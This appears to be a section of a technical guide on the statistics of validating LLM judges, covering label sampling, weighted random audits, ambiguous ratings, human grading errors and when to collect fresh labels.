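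Some evaluators want to measure the judge's agreement with people rather than a model's accuracy. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, derive a bound on the number of labels needed to estimate the intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement between raters. By choosing which items people label, they improved the estimate's precision by up to 41% compared with random sampling. Labels chosen this way can't be used directly in an exact bound on accuracy, because that bound requires random sampling.

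### Finding enough bad outputs

The Rogan-Gladen correction also needs enough good outputs to measure the sensitivity and enough bad ones to measure the false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues first collect a pilot of, for example, ten good and ten bad outputs, and estimate s and f from it. They then divide the remaining labels so that the total numbers of bad and good outputs, m₀ and m₁, satisfy approximately

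m₀ = m₁ × (1/p − 1) × √[ f/(1 − s) ]

The judge wrongly passes 30% of the bad long answers and wrongly fails 10% of the good ones, so the square root in the rule is √(0.30/0.10) = √3. With a raw score of 0.78 and 200 labels, the rule gives 134 good outputs and 66 bad ones. If judge verdicts are unlimited, the corrected score has a standard error of 0.0393 with this split, compared with 0.0428 with 100 of each.

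The recommended split is hard to collect because nobody knows which outputs are bad until people have graded them. Only a fifth of the long answers are bad, so finding 66 bad ones takes about 330 labels, and finding 100 takes about 500. Among short answers, finding 100 would take about 2,000. An evaluator who has graded 330 long answers should use all of them, which gives a standard error of 0.031. Even 200 random labels, with about 160 good outputs and 40 bad ones, give a standard error of 0.0398, almost as small as with the recommended split. Lee and colleagues' rule is therefore most useful when the evaluator already has many labelled outputs and only has to choose which ones to run through the judge.

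If people grade only outputs that the judge failed, every bad output in the calibration set is one that the judge caught, so the estimated false-positive rate is zero. This sampling does find bad outputs more often, since about 64% of the long answers that the judge fails are bad, compared with 20% overall.

### Random audits with known probabilities

The evaluator can grade more of the outputs that the judge failed without introducing this bias, as long as every output has a known chance of selection. Suppose people grade a random 10% of the long answers that the judge failed and 2% of those that it passed. For the 2,500 long answers, the expected numbers are:

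| | Judge passed: all | Judge passed: graded | Judge failed: all | Judge failed: graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,800 | 36 | 200 | 20 |
| Bad | 150 | 3 | 350 | 35 |

Of the 94 labeled outputs, 38 are bad, twice the share expected in a simple random sample. The judge passed 3 of these 38, so counting all labels equally would give a false-positive rate of 8%. Instead, each label should be weighted by the number of outputs it represents, which is 50 if the judge passed the output and 10 if it failed it. Weighting gives the correct false-positive rate of 150/500, or 30%, and the correct share of good outputs, 80%.

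Ameur and colleagues combine this weighting with a prediction for every output. The estimate is the average over all outputs of

m + (R/φ)(Y − m)

This is the signal from their confidence sequences, without θ subtracted. The prediction m can use the judge's verdict and other features, φ is the probability that people grade the output, R is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise, and Y is the human grade. Because R/φ equals 1 on average, the expected value of the expression is m + (Y − m), or Y. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the model of the judge is completely wrong, and a poor prediction only makes it less precise. As with the isotonic curve, each prediction has to come from a model fitted without that output's label.

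Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable. In the table, the estimated number of bad outputs the judge passed depends on three labels, each standing for 50 outputs. With two such labels, the estimated false-positive rate would be 22%, and with four it would be 36%. Ameur and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability and otherwise make φ proportional to the expected spread of the human grade given the judge's verdict and the other features.

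They estimate that spread from a first wave of random labels and use it to plan a second. In simulations with 20,000 agent runs, this barely helped. The variance was 7.6% above the ideal, compared with 7.7% when every run had the same probability of being labeled. With 500,000 runs, the excess fell to 1.8%. For most evaluations, a uniform random audit within each stratum is simpler and about as good.

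Knowing the selection probabilities matters more than optimising them. In the test with 48 cells described earlier, a random audit of 12% of the runs was more accurate than cell-by-cell correction, even when the correction used 4,800 calibration labels, because the audit doesn't need the judge's error rates in each cell. The researchers don't report how many runs the 12% represents, so the comparison doesn't show which method uses fewer labels.

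Ameur and colleagues also tested a method that uses no human labels. If three judges make independent errors and each has a positive J, their patterns of agreement determine the true accuracy. The method's average error was below 0.01 when the judges' errors were nearly independent, but rose to 0.034 as those errors became more dependent. The average error of a human audit of 10% of the runs stayed below 0.01. Because real judges share many errors, Ameur and colleagues recommend the audit as the default when there is money for human labels.

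### When more than one grade is defensible

These methods treat the human label as the truth, but people can reasonably disagree about whether, for example, a summary is fluent or a reply is rude. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which the grading instructions allow several reasonable ratings. Most evaluations force each grader to choose one, but the researchers propose letting graders mark every rating they consider reasonable. They call the marked ratings a response set.

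Requiring human labelers to choose between pass and fail can make the wrong judge look better. Suppose that, of 100 outputs, 60 are clearly acceptable, 20 are clearly unacceptable, and 20 could reasonably get either grade. The labelers fail 15 of the ambiguous outputs and pass the other 5. Judge A fails all 20 ambiguous outputs, judge B passes all 20, and both grade the clear cases correctly. Judge A therefore agrees with the human labels on 95% of outputs, and judge B on only 85%. But if the evaluator wants to count the outputs a reasonable person could accept, the correct count is 80, which is the number judge B passes. Judge A passes 60, which is the correct count if the evaluator wants only clearly acceptable outputs.

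Across 11 grading tasks and 9 commercial language models, judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. In an example from the preprint of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, one agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first for grading the fluency of summaries, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models are old, but the cause has little to do with their ability, since two equally capable judges can resolve ambiguous cases differently.

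In these experiments, only the models gave response sets. The human datasets contained forced choices, so the researchers varied their assumption about how often a person who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. The measured losses depend on that assumption.

They first recommend writing instructions that settle the ambiguous cases, or adding an explicit "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, graders should give response sets. Evaluators who already have forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In the experiments, 100 items rated both ways were enough to select judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

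How the evaluator combines several graders' labels also changes θ itself. If each grader independently has a 70% chance of passing an output, the output has a 78% chance of passing by a majority of three, and a 34% chance if all three must pass it. A certificate has to state which rule defines a good output, because the same assistant can meet a standard under one rule and miss it under another.

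### Errors in the human labels

Even when an output has only one correct grade, people sometimes get it wrong. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), pairs of human graders had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801 on 1,994 items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In a stratum where half of the outputs pass, a kappa of 0.80 means two graders disagree on about 10% of them.

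Choi and colleagues describe human errors with the same formula as judge errors. If graders pass a share s_H of truly good outputs and f_H of truly bad ones, they pass a share

r = s_H θ + f_H (1 − θ)

of all outputs. Every bound from human labels is a bound on r. Suppose that s_H is 0.97 and f_H is 0.10. People would pass 92.7% of the short answers, although 95% are good, and 53.5% of the agent tasks, although only half are good.

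When graders are too harsh, a lower bound on accuracy is still true but lower than it needs to be. When they are too lenient, it can be false. If the evaluator can defend an upper limit on f_H, the bound for judge errors from the section on simultaneous bounds also works for people. With s_H set to its maximum of 1, it becomes

θ ≥ (r_low − f_H) / (1 − f_H)

where r_low is the exact lower bound from the human labels. If f_H is at most 0.10, the joint bounds of 0.91, 0.68 and 0.25 fall to 0.90, 0.65 and 0.16. Lenient grading reduces the bound most in the weakest stratum, which has the most bad outputs to pass by mistake.

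To estimate the graders' error rates, the evaluator needs a set of outputs with more reliable grades, for example from a panel of experts. Choi and colleagues show that the size of this set limits the precision of the final score. An evaluator who has only one label per output and knows nothing about the graders' reliability can't determine the true accuracy.

Human errors also distort the measured quality of the judge. About 39% of the short answers that the graders above fail are good, because good answers are so common that even a 3% error rate produces many wrong failures. The judge correctly passes most of these answers, but each pass counts as a false positive. If human and judge errors are independent, the judge's measured false-positive rate on short answers is 0.43 instead of the true 0.10, and its measured J is 0.52 instead of 0.85.

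The Rogan-Gladen formula with these measured rates still returns r on the same outputs. But the rates no longer carry over to outputs of different quality, so the formula loses its main advantage over PPI. If the true accuracy of short answers fell to 0.80, the formula with the old rates would give 0.68.

Additional review helps only if it covers the labels that are wrong. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and the judge label each conversation independently. If they agree, that label is final; otherwise, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides.

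On agent tasks, this procedure would barely improve the labels. The judge passes 70% of bad agent tasks, so it would agree with most of the human graders' false passes. If the judge's errors are independent of the human graders' and the second reviewer is always right, the share of agent tasks labelled good would fall only from 53.5% to 53.3%. The evaluator can fix this by also sending a random share of the agreements to a second reviewer who doesn't see the judge's verdict, and weighting the results as in a random audit.

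### When to renew the labels

Different changes affect different parts of the evidence:

| Change | What remains usable | What the evaluator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version or judge prompt | The human labels | Run the new judge on the labelled outputs and measure s and f again |
| New version of the evaluated model | The inputs | Collect new outputs and human labels |
| More or fewer queries in a known stratum | The bound for each stratum | Combine the bounds with the new weights |
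| New kinds of queries within a stratum | The old labels, for the old queries only | Label a fresh random sample |
| New grading rules | The inputs and outputs | Have people grade the outputs again |

A new judge is the easiest change to deal with, because bounds based only on human labels don't depend on the judge. The evaluator should measure the new judge's errors directly instead of adjusting the old judge's results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested whether a calibration carries over from one version of a judge to the next. Reusing the calibration helped modestly with Qwen judges and made predictions worse with Gemma judges. If the evaluator used the labels to choose the new judge or write its prompt, a certificate needs fresh labels.

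Providers can also change a judge without telling its users. *Who Drifted* (2026) detects this with an anchor set, a fixed group of human-labeled outputs that the judge grades repeatedly. If the scores on the anchors change, the judge must have changed. If only the scores on new outputs change, the cause is the evaluated system or its users. A separate e-process monitors the anchors, so the evaluator can check them at any time. Anchors can't show whether an unchanged judge is making more mistakes on new kinds of output.

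An unchanged judge can start making mistakes when users' behaviour or an application's policies change, as *PromptOps* (2026) points out. Finding these mistakes takes regular human grading of current outputs. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that has people grade about 300 outputs a week. The sample covers outputs that the judge accepted, sent for revision or rejected, with extra weight on recently added titles. Throughout a large online test, the judge's disagreement with people stayed within the range of people's disagreement with each other. The reviewers still found recurring problems that the agreement scores didn't reveal, including gaps in the grading criteria.

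With a weekly sample of 300, the evaluator can quickly detect a change in the overall score, but not in a small stratum. Under proportional allocation, people would grade 15 agent tasks a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy on these tasks from 0.50 to 0.30 with a 5% test, the evaluator needs about 71 labels from before the change and 71 from after it. Collecting the labels from after the change would take almost five weeks at 15 a week, but less than two at 60 a week.
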